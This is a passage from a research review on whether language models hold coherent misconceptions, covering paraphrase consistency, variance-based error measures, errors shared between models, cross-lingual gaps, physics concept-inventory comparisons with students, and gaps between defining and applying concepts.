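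When GPT-4.1 failed a question in its original wording, it answered correctly in at least one other wording 20.4% of the time on SimpleQA and 44.8% on TruthfulQA. Faghih and colleagues take such successes as evidence that the model has stored the answer but can't always recall it. They argue that a model is very unlikely to guess the right answer when it can write anything. This is convincing for a question with thousands of plausible answers, but less so for one about a year or a nationality. With eight independent tries, a guesser with a 5% chance each time succeeds at least once 34% of the time. A stricter test is whether the model got a failed question right in most of the other wordings. GPT-4.1 did so for only 7.2% of failed questions on SimpleQA and 13.5% on TruthfulQA.

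The TruthfulQA result is still evidence that a model doesn't always hold a stable misconception when it repeats a popular error. If it did, it should give nearly the same wrong answer in every wording, but GPT-4.1 gave the right answer at least once for almost half of the questions it had failed. The evidence is thin because it rests on about 96 questions and because the model had declined to answer about 40% of them rather than saying something false.

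The grading also misses some changes in the answers. Suppose a model's answer to one wording of a question is that summer is hot because the Earth is nearer the Sun, and its answer to another is that the Sun burns more fiercely in June. Both answers get the label "incorrect", so they count as agreement. A question labelled "incorrect" in every wording may therefore have had several unrelated wrong answers, so 29.7% is a minimum for how often GPT-4.1's answers changed.

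Grading answers only as right or wrong misses changes from one wrong answer to another. The mathematics results give some idea of how many, because the researchers also compared the numbers the models gave. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, two wordings of a question led GPT-3.5 to different results 16% of the time under right-or-wrong grading, and 24% when different wrong numbers also counted as different. For the smallest Qwen-3 model, the figure rose from 23% to 42%. For GPT-4.1, which made few errors, it rose only from 8% to 10%. On SimpleQA, half of GPT-4.1's answers were wrong, so right-or-wrong grading could be hiding many more changes there.

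Faghih and colleagues also tried to help models recall what they had stored by having them write several paraphrases of a SimpleQA question before answering it. Six of the seven models they tested then got more questions right, but the gains were small. GPT-4.1, for example, rose from 39.4% to 41.8%. For some models, the main change was that they answered more questions. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its incorrect answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 19% to 15%, which looks more like extra guessing than better recall.

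Wording may matter partly because models associate sentence patterns with subjects. *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, by Zewe, describes experiments by Chantal Shaib, Vinith Suriyakumar and their co-workers. When they replaced the words of a question with random ones but kept its grammar, models often still gave the original answer. For example, a model that has learned to answer "Where is Paris located?" might reply "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" When the researchers kept the meaning but changed the grammar, models often failed. Knowledge that depends on grammar in this way is an extreme case of a fragment triggered by context, since the grammar has nothing to do with the subject. A test of stability therefore has to vary a question's grammar as well as its vocabulary.

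### Separating steady errors from varying ones

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error comes from answers that vary. The method is easiest to follow with squared errors and a question that has four options, of which A is correct. The correct answer is then the list (1, 0, 0, 0), and a model that answers B has given (0, 1, 0, 0). To get the error, subtract one list from the other, square each difference and add up the squares. Every wrong answer has an error of 1 + 1 = 2. Averaged over many samples, the error splits into two parts:

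error = bias² + variance.

The squared bias is the squared distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. The variance is the average squared distance between the model's individual answers and its own average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

| What the model answers | Average answer | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
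| Always B | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C and D equally often | (0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 2 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| All four equally often | (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4) | 3/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| A nine times in ten, otherwise B | (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0) | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

In the second row, the average answer differs from the correct one by 1 on option A and by 1/3 on each of the other three, so the squared bias is 1 + 3 × 1/9 = 4/3. The total error is 2, which leaves 2/3 for the variance, a third of the total. In the third row, a quarter of the answers are right, so the total error is 3/4 × 2 = 3/2. The squared bias is (3/4)² + 3 × (1/4)² = 3/4, half of the total error.

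This measure can mislead. The model in the last row makes the same mistake whenever it goes wrong, yet its error-incoherence is 0.9, far higher than for blind guessing. A high value therefore means that the model would probably get the question right on another try, not that its wrong answers differ from one another. The measure also treats each question separately, so a model could score zero on every question in a test by repeating one wrong answer to each, even if those answers contradicted each other.

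Hägele and colleagues took at least 30 samples for nearly every question. On multiple-choice tests, they placed ten sets of worked examples before the question and drew three answers with each set, varying both the context and the random draw. They tested three commercial models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini) and the open Qwen3 family. Their main results use a version of the formula based on the logarithms of probabilities, which gives different values from those in the table, but they found the same trends with squared errors.

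Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning, on both science questions and programming tasks. Models reason longer about harder questions, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared samples for the same question. Samples with longer-than-usual reasoning had much higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, at about the same accuracy. The longer reasoning may not have caused the varying answers, since a model that is switching between options may reason longer as a result. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

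Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions in a test of general knowledge. As the models grew, their remaining errors on easy questions became more consistent across repeated tries. Their errors on the hardest questions varied as much as those of smaller models or more, though this trend was noisy. Hard questions are therefore a poor place to look for misconceptions in large models, since many of the errors would go away on another try. An error on an easier question, such as what causes the seasons, is more likely to be consistent.

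### Wrong answers that a model keeps repeating

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, called an error self-consistent if the model gave the same wrong answer, allowing for differences in phrasing, at temperature zero and in 15 further samples. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger models made far fewer varying errors on science questions, but about as many self-consistent ones or slightly more. So as models improve, self-consistent errors make up a growing share of the remaining errors, which agrees with what Hägele and colleagues found for easy questions.

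Self-consistent errors, in which a model repeats the same wrong answer across samples, are hard to detect from its outputs alone. A common way to detect mistakes is to look for disagreement between samples, but Tan and colleagues found that this did about as well as chance or worse on self-consistent errors.

Other experiments measured how often a model's consistent answers are wrong. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 people on a graduate course drew 50 samples per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family. One test was GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions. In 77% of cases, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of the samples, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. On 28% of the questions, its answers were consistent but wrong for everyone who ran them, even though they had written their own prompts.

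Some of this steadiness depended on how the answer options were arranged. Ding shuffled the options for 48 questions and sampled again. GPT-4.1 kept the same majority answer in every order for only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini for 35%. Both models chose option D too rarely, whatever it contained. A preference for certain letters can lead a model to repeat a wrong answer consistently even if it has no belief about the content. The answer key may also be wrong for a few questions, so some of the models' "errors" may be correct answers.

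Most of the models in these experiments are now old. The newest of Faghih and colleagues' 13 main models, GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3, came out in April 2025. Ding ran a small check on more recent models, sampling ten answers to each of 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7, a 2026 model, gave a steady answer to 88% of them, and 36% of those answers were wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, also from 2026, 20% of the steady answers were wrong. The percentages are rough because there were so few questions, and Anthropic has released stronger models since, but these two models still repeated wrong answers.

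*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that leading models rarely vary their answers on the American law school admission test, which tests reasoning more than factual knowledge. They gave the same answer in all five samples for 89–95% of questions in a large set, while small models did so for 35–45%. The study concludes that when a leading model is wrong, it typically picks the same wrong option all five times. However, its figures for Claude Opus 4 don't fit this conclusion well. The model's first answer was wrong on about 30 of 1,037 questions, and taking the majority of five answers corrected 13 of them. A large share of a model's few errors may therefore vary between samples, even if its answers almost never do.

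### Wrong answers that different models share

If separate models make the same mistake, the cause is probably something they share, such as their training text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On another set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, two models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

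*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even closer agreement. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of questions at least one model had the right answer. Ding found signs of similar agreement between models from different companies. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 science questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. Their preferences for particular letters would have produced about 5 matches.

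Tan and colleagues, by contrast, describe self-consistent errors as mostly specific to one model. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The two findings are compatible, because two models may share few errors overall and still tend to agree when both are wrong. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, and the models had few wrong options to choose from. Tan and colleagues started from all of one model's self-consistent errors, including those on questions that the other model got right, and the models wrote their own answers.

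*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* calls the shared errors "shared misconceptions", which goes further than the evidence. Writers of multiple-choice tests try to make the wrong options tempting, and one wrong option is often much more tempting than the rest. Models that don't know the answer will tend to pick that one. Their agreement doesn't show that any of them would make the related mistakes on other questions.

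Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested whether a model tends to get certain questions right or wrong together, as it should if they depend on the same missing knowledge. Within a single model, Ali found no detectable grouping of this kind among independently drawn answers. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, which came mainly from one small model. These results are some evidence that errors that vary between samples don't come from a shared gap in knowledge that shows up in some samples and not in others. They reveal little about steady misconceptions, because answers that stay the same in every sample can't vary together.

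### Asking in another language

Translating a question changes its wording far more than a paraphrase does. von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026), in *PolyFact*, assembled 60,000 facts in 12 languages to study a common problem, that models trained mostly on English know many facts which they fail to state reliably in other languages. (They also tried training models to be more consistent, but consistency that comes from training raises the separate question of whether the belief has changed.)

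*Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) asked four open models, including Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-20b, to complete facts in their own words in different languages. The researchers drew ten answers at each of two temperatures, using randomly chosen wordings, and translated the answers into English to compare how often each one came up. The answers differed systematically between languages. Because the researchers compared whole sets of answers rather than single ones, a near-tie between two answers could not by itself produce a large difference.

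A model's answers might differ between languages because it has learned a separate, firm falsehood in one of them, or because it has one store of facts that is harder to reach from some languages. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these explanations by splitting the errors into a steady part and a varying part, much as Hägele and colleagues did. They concluded that varying answers are a key cause of the gap between languages. Combining several answers to reduce the variation improved models' transfer of facts across languages by up to 12 percentage points. Combining answers wouldn't help a model that confidently gave the same false answer every time.

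*On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) traces many of the inconsistencies to names. A model may fail to connect the names that two languages use for the same person or place. Adding the English name to the prompt substantially improved both accuracy and consistency, which again suggests that the model had stored the fact and needed a cue to recall it. But these experiments mostly use simple facts about people and places. On subjects where speakers of different languages tend to believe different things, a model could still have learned a separate error in each language.

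A model can be consistent between languages because it is right in both or because it is wrong in the same way in both. To avoid rewarding consistent errors, *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) counts only the claims that a model judges correctly in English and measures how many it also judges correctly in the other language. That makes sense for a measure of reliability, but it leaves out claims the model gets wrong in both languages, which matter most for studying misconceptions. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) suggests a more useful approach. It classifies each pair of answers by whether both, one or neither is right, and accounts for this when comparing consistency. Among the pairs in which both answers are wrong, a researcher could look for the same false explanation in Spanish and in Bulgarian, which would be hard to attribute to the phrasing of one English sentence.

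### What a stable wrong answer shows

A coherent misconception requires a consistent wrong answer, but many consistent wrong answers don't reflect a wider misunderstanding. When GPT-4 gave the same wrong birth date to 32 wordings of a question, it had either memorised a false date or kept producing the same guess, and little follows from a birth date beyond a person's age and star sign. A model could also have memorised a false sentence about summer, and would then repeat it however the question was worded, in every language.

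## Do models make the mistakes that people make?

A model that has memorised a false sentence about summer is repeating a person's mistake. Models may also have absorbed intuitive theories from what people write, such as theories of motion or the seasons. If so, they should favour the same wrong answers as people, and do so on every question that depends on the same idea.

### Popular falsehoods

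In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories, that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. When they asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, it answered that you may develop arthritis.

This is an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that is likely in the model's training text. GPT-3 also answered that 1241 × 123 is 14,812 (it is 152,643), but that is an ordinary failure to learn, which better training should fix. Imitative falsehoods are different because a model that gets better at predicting what people write should also get better at reproducing their popular errors.

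The results fitted this expectation, since the largest models in a family were generally the least truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model repeated that you smash a mirror, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. Small models scored well partly because they said very little, and any answer without a false statement counted as truthful, even "No comment". But when Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones. This suggests that popular beliefs, rather than the form of the questions, probably caused the larger models' errors.

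Prompts that encouraged GPT-3 to be truthful raised its score to 58%, compared with 94% for a person who could use the internet. But the encouragement seems mostly to have replaced false answers with evasive ones, since only 21% of GPT-3's answers were both true and informative, and that share hardly changed from one prompt to another. The higher score is therefore weak evidence that GPT-3 knew the truth and had been imitating a mistaken speaker.

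Larger models no longer do worse on TruthfulQA. Faghih and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 20% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 65% for the largest, and GPT-4.1 reached 76%. They gave credit only for correct answers, so GPT-3's 21% is a fairer comparison than its 58%. Fine-tuning probably explains much of the improvement. The questions have also been public since 2021, so newer models may have learned the answers from TruthfulQA itself.

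These results show that models repeated popular errors, but they can't show whether the models had absorbed theories. The false beliefs about knuckles and mirrors are unrelated, and a model could learn each from one much-repeated sentence.

### Tests built around misconceptions

Physics teachers have tests that suit the question better. A concept inventory is a multiple-choice test of the basic ideas in a subject, and researchers base its wrong options on what students believe. *Evaluating the Force Concept Inventory for different student groups* (2015) reports that the wrong options usually, but not always, correspond to common misconceptions. The Force Concept Inventory has 30 questions about force and motion, each with five options.

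One of them is a version of the tossed-coin question. A boy throws a steel ball straight up, and the student has to say which forces act on it after it leaves his hand, ignoring the air. The right answer is gravity alone. Three of the wrong options include an upward force that fades, and they differ in how long that force lasts and how gravity acts. In the fourth wrong option, the ball comes down because objects naturally tend to rest on the ground. West (2023) reports in *AI and the FCI* that 38% of the students in one of his college classes chose an option with an upward force, even after a semester of physics.

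Researchers have also identified which misconceptions the questions can reveal. The list in *A three-year comparative study of dominant misconceptions among first-year physics students* (2023) includes "active force wears out" and "greater mass implies greater force". Several questions can reveal the same misconception, so the inventory can show whether someone applies it consistently.

### ChatGPT's errors about force

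In *Could an Artificial-Intelligence agent pass an introductory physics course?*, Kortemeyer (2023) gave the inventory to an early GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, describing the figures in words. It got 18 of the 30 questions right, about the level of a student who has just begun to grasp Newton's physics. Kortemeyer saw signs of the impetus theory in its errors. More than once, ChatGPT chose an option in which an object moves off in the direction of a new push, as if it had not already been moving. On two questions, it said that the more active of two objects exerted the greater force.

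Other answers looked less like a beginner's. Before taking West's course, nearly 75% of his students thought that a large truck exerts more force than a small car in a head-on collision, but ChatGPT correctly answered that the forces are equal. This doesn't directly contradict its errors about active objects, since neither vehicle is obviously the active one. Wheeler, Scherr and Lovitt, in *ChatGPT Reflects Student Misconceptions*, found a similar pattern over repeated trials. ChatGPT averaged 88% on the four questions about equal and opposite forces, but only 23% on the questions about describing motion. It may have done well on the first group because "for every action there is an equal and opposite reaction" is one of the most quoted sentences in physics.

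The question about the steel ball gave conflicting results. In Kortemeyer's test, ChatGPT chose an upward force that fades as the ball rises. A few weeks later, West asked an updated version of ChatGPT, which chose gravity alone and explained that nothing pushes the ball upwards once it has left the hand. A model with the impetus theory should be more likely to miss this question than any other. But people are inconsistent too, as Ranney found with the pendulum and the trapeze artist. A fair comparison would measure how consistently students and models choose the options that express the same misconception, which none of these three studies did.

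Studies disagree about how human the models' errors look. *Advances in apparent conceptual physics reasoning in GPT-4* (West, 2023) reports that almost all of GPT-3.5's explanations for its wrong answers seemed random or self-contradictory, whereas students tend to reason sensibly from a false premise. For example, when asked where a ball on a string would go if the string broke while the ball was moving north, GPT-3.5 correctly said that the ball would continue in a straight line, but then said that this line led east and that gravity would bend it towards the west.

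Wheeler and colleagues saw more resemblance to students. They asked ChatGPT about a sliding hockey puck that receives a sideways kick. In one answer, it added the two speeds as if they were plain numbers, a common student error. But in another, it treated the kick as a lasting force that bent the puck's path. One misconception would not readily produce both answers.

Both research groups also found an error that West would not expect from students. Asked about a rocket that drifts through space and then fires its engine at right angles to its motion, ChatGPT said the rocket would travel in a circle. That would be true if the thrust kept turning to stay at right angles to the motion, as gravity does for a satellite in a circular orbit. ChatGPT seems to have answered a more familiar problem than the one it was given.

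Much stronger models still do this. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) tested models up to Claude Opus 5.5 on quantum field theory. Conceptual errors were uncommon among the strongest models, but these models sometimes gave a familiar textbook result instead of the one the question required. This kind of error comes from knowing textbooks well rather than from everyday experience of moving things.

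### Comparing wrong answers with students' choices

In *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025) tested Llama and Qwen models of many sizes on 3,202 four-option questions that students had also answered. When a model was wrong, it chose the students' most common wrong answer 49–59% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

A better comparison is with how often students who get a question wrong pick the most common wrong answer. Liu and colleagues explain their scoring with an example in which 30%, 20% and 15% of students choose the three wrong options. In that example, 46% of the students who were wrong (30 out of 65) chose the most common wrong answer. If real questions are similar, the models, when wrong, chose the most common wrong answer about as often as students did.

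This may just mean that one wrong option was more tempting than the rest, as may also be true of the errors that models share with one another. Liu and colleagues also compared the likelihood that models assigned to each wrong answer with the share of students who chose it. For five of the models, the correlation was 0.28–0.37 when they were shown all the options together, but 0.13–0.18 when they scored each answer separately. A model with a misconception should rate the matching answer as plausible even without the alternatives. But the separate scores also depend on how each answer is phrased, so the lower correlation is only weak evidence against shared misconceptions.

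Kortemeyer, Babayeva and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System*, gave GPT-4o screenshots of 54 concept inventories, asking each question three times. It averaged 71% in English. On an astronomy test that covers the seasons, it scored 78%, compared with 41–54% for students who had taken a course. When all three of its answers to a question were wrong, they were identical 53% of the time, against about 6% expected by chance. GPT-4o therefore tended to repeat the same wrong answers, but the researchers did not check whether these were also the wrong answers students chose most often.

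*Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues, 2026) compared three models with 267 physics students on a new 21-question test about how motion looks to different observers. The test was not public at the time, so the models could not have learned its answers. Each model answered every question 30 times. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97%, Gemini 3 Pro 89% and GPT-5.2, with its reasoning mode turned off, 73%. The students averaged 62%.

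The models' most common wrong answers often differed from the students', especially when a model chose one wrong answer frequently. Across the three models, there were 20 cases in which a model got a question wrong at least once. In 7 of them, its most common wrong answer was also the students', though with only a few options, some of these matches would happen by chance. In all 7, the model chose that answer less than a quarter of the time. In nine cases, a model chose one wrong answer at least 40% of the time, and in all nine the students' most common wrong answer was a different one.

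### Misread diagrams

The difference arises mainly because the models misread pictures. In one question, Alice passes a bridge on a boat just as a drone sets off across the river, and students have to say how fast the drone moves from her point of view. The drone flies at right angles to the boat's course, so it moves faster relative to Alice than to someone on the bridge. About 84% of students got this right. GPT-5.2 answered all 30 times that the speeds of the boat and the drone were needed. According to its written descriptions, it had misread the drawing as showing the drone flying partly along the river, and it then applied the physics correctly.

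Kortemeyer and colleagues also found that diagrams caused many of the errors. GPT-4o was right 81% of the time on questions without pictures and 79% when the picture was unnecessary, but only 49% when the picture was needed to answer.

Some of GPT-5.2's errors did involve physics, and most of these disappeared when Tufino and colleagues turned on its reasoning mode. Its accuracy rose from 60% to 100% on a question about a pendulum in free fall and from 43% to over 90% on one about orbits, but stayed near zero on the drone question. The improvements suggest that GPT-5.2 had the physics knowledge it needed but did not always use it without reasoning.

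Another error depended on a single word. The English translation of one question used "comoving", a term physicists associate with Einstein's relativity, and GPT-5.2 answered the question wrong 97% of the time. When the researchers replaced the word with "attached", the error rate fell to 20%. The original wording seems to have triggered a fragment of knowledge.

### Purpose and essence in biology

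Biology is another place to look for intuitive theories in models. People often explain living things by purpose, saying for example that giraffes grew long necks to reach high leaves. They also tend to think that all members of a species share an inner essence, which makes it hard to see how one species could change into another. Both ideas are common in written text, and even biologists write that an organ is "for" something, so models have had ample opportunity to learn them.

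None of the studies described here tests for either idea. Liu and colleagues used 946 biology questions, but their headline results combine these with questions on five other subjects. A useful test would look for errors that occur together. Someone who thinks in terms of essences should underestimate how much individuals of a species vary, and should also expect evolution to change all of them at once. A model that made only one of these errors might just have copied it.

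### A theory, a copied sentence or a character

A model that chose the fading upward force might have something like the impetus theory, or it might have copied a sentence about tossed balls. It might also be playing someone who believes in impetus, like the models Sturgeon and colleagues trained to play historical figures.

Recent models can play such a character. *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?* (Yeltekin, 2026) uses 60 questions based on 30 misconceptions that beginning programmers have about Python. One is that Python always checks both conditions joined by "and", when in fact it skips the second if the first is false. Each question asks what a short program does, and at least one wrong answer is what someone with the misconception would expect.

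The six commercial models, among them Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, answered all 60 questions correctly. When Yeltekin described a misconception and told them to answer as if they had it, they gave the matching wrong answer 85–97% of the time. Some smaller models were much worse. Qwen3-Coder, a programming model, gave the matching answer only 45% of the time, because it tended to start from the misconception and then switch to solving the problem correctly.

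Models have become better at reasoning like a beginner since 2023, when West could not get GPT-4 to do so in physics, although his prompts did not specify a particular misconception. Training can also give a model a misconception, but the model does not always apply it as a student would. In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on a single algebra error also made it on problems where it did not apply.

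These results confirm that a model can imitate a misconception even when it can answer correctly, but they don't show that models imitate mistaken speakers without being asked.

The best hint of that comes from a question West asked GPT-4 in the voice of a parent who had been pushing toy vehicles off a table and wondered whether the big truck flew further than the little car because it was bulkier. GPT-4 answered that the truck's greater mass gave it more momentum, which carried it further. Yet it had correctly answered the inventory's question about two balls of different weight leaving a table. The informal style may have led it to answer as a non-expert would. But GPT-4 may just have been agreeing with the parent, who had suggested the wrong explanation. The question was also harder than the inventory's, and West tried only three of this kind.

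A better test would combine unfamiliar questions with a change of speaker. The experimenter could ask what would happen to a ball thrown upwards if gravity disappeared just after it left the hand. In Newton's physics, the ball would keep going at the same speed (ignoring the air), but the impetus theory implies that it would slow down and stop. A model with the impetus theory should answer that the ball stops, and so should a model playing someone who believes the theory. A model that had only copied a sentence about tossed balls would have no particular reason to give that answer.

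An experimenter could distinguish the last two by putting the same questions in a physics exam, a pupil's homework and a casual message, and checking whether the errors appear and disappear together as the apparent speaker changes.

None of the studies described here ran this test, and the best current models make too few errors on concept inventories for it to work well. GPT-4 already got 28 of the 30 force questions right in March 2023, and one of its two wrong answers would have been right if air resistance mattered. Gemini 3 Flash missed only 4 of the 21 questions about relative motion, and it misread the picture in all 4. Researchers would need harder subjects or weaker models. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, got 10 of Yeltekin's 60 questions wrong, but there are only two questions for each misconception, so even those errors can't show much about whether its mistakes fit together.

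## Do a model's answers on one subject fit together?

Even when a model makes too few mistakes to compare, researchers can study relational structure, or how the parts of an idea support one another, in its correct answers. A model that can define a haiku should be able to recognise and write one. A model that gives January as the month when the Earth is closest to the Sun should answer "no" when asked whether it is closest in July. If a model's correct answers don't support each other, researchers have less reason to expect its false ones to.

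### Defining a concept and using it

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that exams work for people, despite covering a tiny part of a subject, because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of the usual 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two well-chosen questions will reveal the mistake.

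The paper also puts this argument mathematically. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that labels every relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. F is the set of interpretations that people might have. A smallest possible set of questions S is a "keystone" if, for every f in F,

f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S implies f = f*.

In other words, a person who answers every question in S correctly must have understood the concept. This may not be true of a language model, because a model may misunderstand in ways that no person does. A model that answers every question in S correctly but misinterprets the concept has "potemkin understanding", named after Potemkin villages, façades meant to look like real settlements.

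But F may not be so small, since people can also fail to apply what they say, as Ranney's subjects did with the pendulum and the trapeze.

Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025 to define 32 concepts. Twelve were literary techniques, such as slant rhyme, nine came from game theory, such as Nash equilibrium, and eleven were psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The researchers then tested whether models could use the concepts they had defined correctly, with three kinds of task:

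- **Classifying:** say whether an example is an instance of the concept.
- **Generating:** write an instance that meets extra conditions, such as an analogy about friendship that uses dialogue and includes the word "gravity".
- **Editing:** change an example so that it becomes an instance or stops being one, for instance by filling in the missing part of a haiku.

The table shows how often each model failed. The last column comes from a separate test, described below, of whether models agreed with their own examples. The paper doubles the error rates for the classifying and self-agreement tests so that 1 means pure guessing, but the table gives them before doubling.

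| Model | Classifying | Generating | Editing | Disagreeing with its own examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| Llama 3.3 | 29% | 43% | 36% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% | 7% |

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When asked to write in that scheme, it produced words that didn't rhyme, and it then recognised that they didn't.

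Some of the failures probably had little to do with misunderstanding the concepts. In game theory, Gemini 2.0 failed every generating task but misclassified about 18% of the examples. DeepSeek-R1 failed 63% of the generating tasks and misclassified about 9% of the examples. One of the generating tasks was to construct a three-by-three table of payoffs with no repeated numbers and an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (ones where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse). A person could understand Pareto optimality and still get this wrong. The results for psychological biases have a different weakness. The examples were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the correct answer was the majority view of three psychologists, so some of the answers counted as errors may be reasonable disagreements.

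*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the researchers never gave the tasks to people. Students often memorise definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition doesn't prove understanding in humans either. The post also complains that doubling the error rates makes them look worse than they are, but it then halves the generating and editing rates too, which the paper had not doubled. Its author still doubts that people would fail as often as the models did.

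Mancoridis and colleagues partly answer the point about definitions. They also required a model to classify several examples correctly before crediting it with understanding, and its performance on further examples was only modestly better. So the gap between defining and using a concept seems real for these models, though its size is uncertain. This gap fits the fragment view, since a model could learn the definition of a haiku from a sentence that appears on thousands of web pages without connecting that definition to how it writes poems.

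### Disagreeing with its own examples

A model that fails to use a concept might have a consistent but wrong version of it, or several versions that conflict. To distinguish these, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models for five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate query, they asked the same model whether each one was an example. A model that always used the 5-8-5 rule would write 5-8-5 poems and later accept them as haikus, so its answers would be wrong but consistent. A model with conflicting versions would sometimes reject its own haikus.

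GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet disagreed with their own labels almost a third of the time. In game theory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was no more consistent than chance. But DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which reason at length before answering, disagreed with their own labels only about 2% of the time.

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the failures reflect incoherence and not just wrong concepts. The evidence supports this for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, but less so for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0, which rarely contradicted themselves yet failed at least as many of the generating and editing tasks. These two models might have had a stable wrong concept that didn't match their definition, or they might have understood the concept but struggled with the extra conditions, which the self-agreement test left out. The published rates only count errors. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing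 the errors with each other, for example by checking whether all of a model's bad haikus have the same wrong number of syllables.

In another test, the models started from general-knowledge questions they had answered correctly. They wrote and answered related questions, then graded those answers along with others they had deliberately made slightly wrong. The grades were wrong about 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues treat this as a minimum for how often models misunderstand, because a model might also approve a wrong answer without anyone noticing. But it is a minimum only if every slip counts as a misunderstanding.

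In one of the paper's examples, Claude correctly answered that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question asking how two people are related if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers, and answered that they are third cousins. Claude later graded this answer as wrong, but it was right, because the brothers were the two people's great-grandfathers, so the pair share great-great-grandparents. Claude may have just miscounted the generations while grading, which would not mean that it misunderstood what a cousin is.

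More recent work has found a similar gap between recognising something and applying it, but the gap varies widely between tests. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could recognise what a character in a story knows and use this to predict or judge the character's behaviour. For example, a model might recognise that a shopper doesn't know the food in a sealed packet is mouldy, yet predict that she will refuse to buy it. On one set of stories, a Llama model recognised the character's state of mind 99.4% of the time but applied it correctly only 27.5% of the time. On a second set, the gap was under 9 percentage points for all models. On a third, a Qwen model did better at following how characters' states of mind changed than at identifying them. Since the gap can shrink or even reverse, it is unlikely to come from a general inability to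 apply knowledge. The study also found that models could recover part of the lost accuracy.

### Opposites, reversals and combined facts

Logic sets a stricter standard for whether answers fit together. If a model's probabilities are coherent, then for any statements A and B,

P(A) + P(not A) = 1 and P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

A model that gives an 80% chance that the Earth is closest to the Sun in July, and a 70% chance that it isn't, has no consistent view, right or wrong.

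Early language models often failed tests of this kind. *Unpacking Large Language Models with Conceptual Consistency* (Sahu, Cogswell and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2019 test that paired "Is the rose red?" with "What color is the rose?" A model that answers "no" and then "red" has contradicted itself. But contradictions can have a trivial cause, such as the tendency of some small models to say "yes" to everything, which Sahu and colleagues noticed. Such a model would agree with a statement and its negation whatever the subject. To allow for this, the researchers matched each question whose correct answer was "yes" with one whose correct answer was "no".

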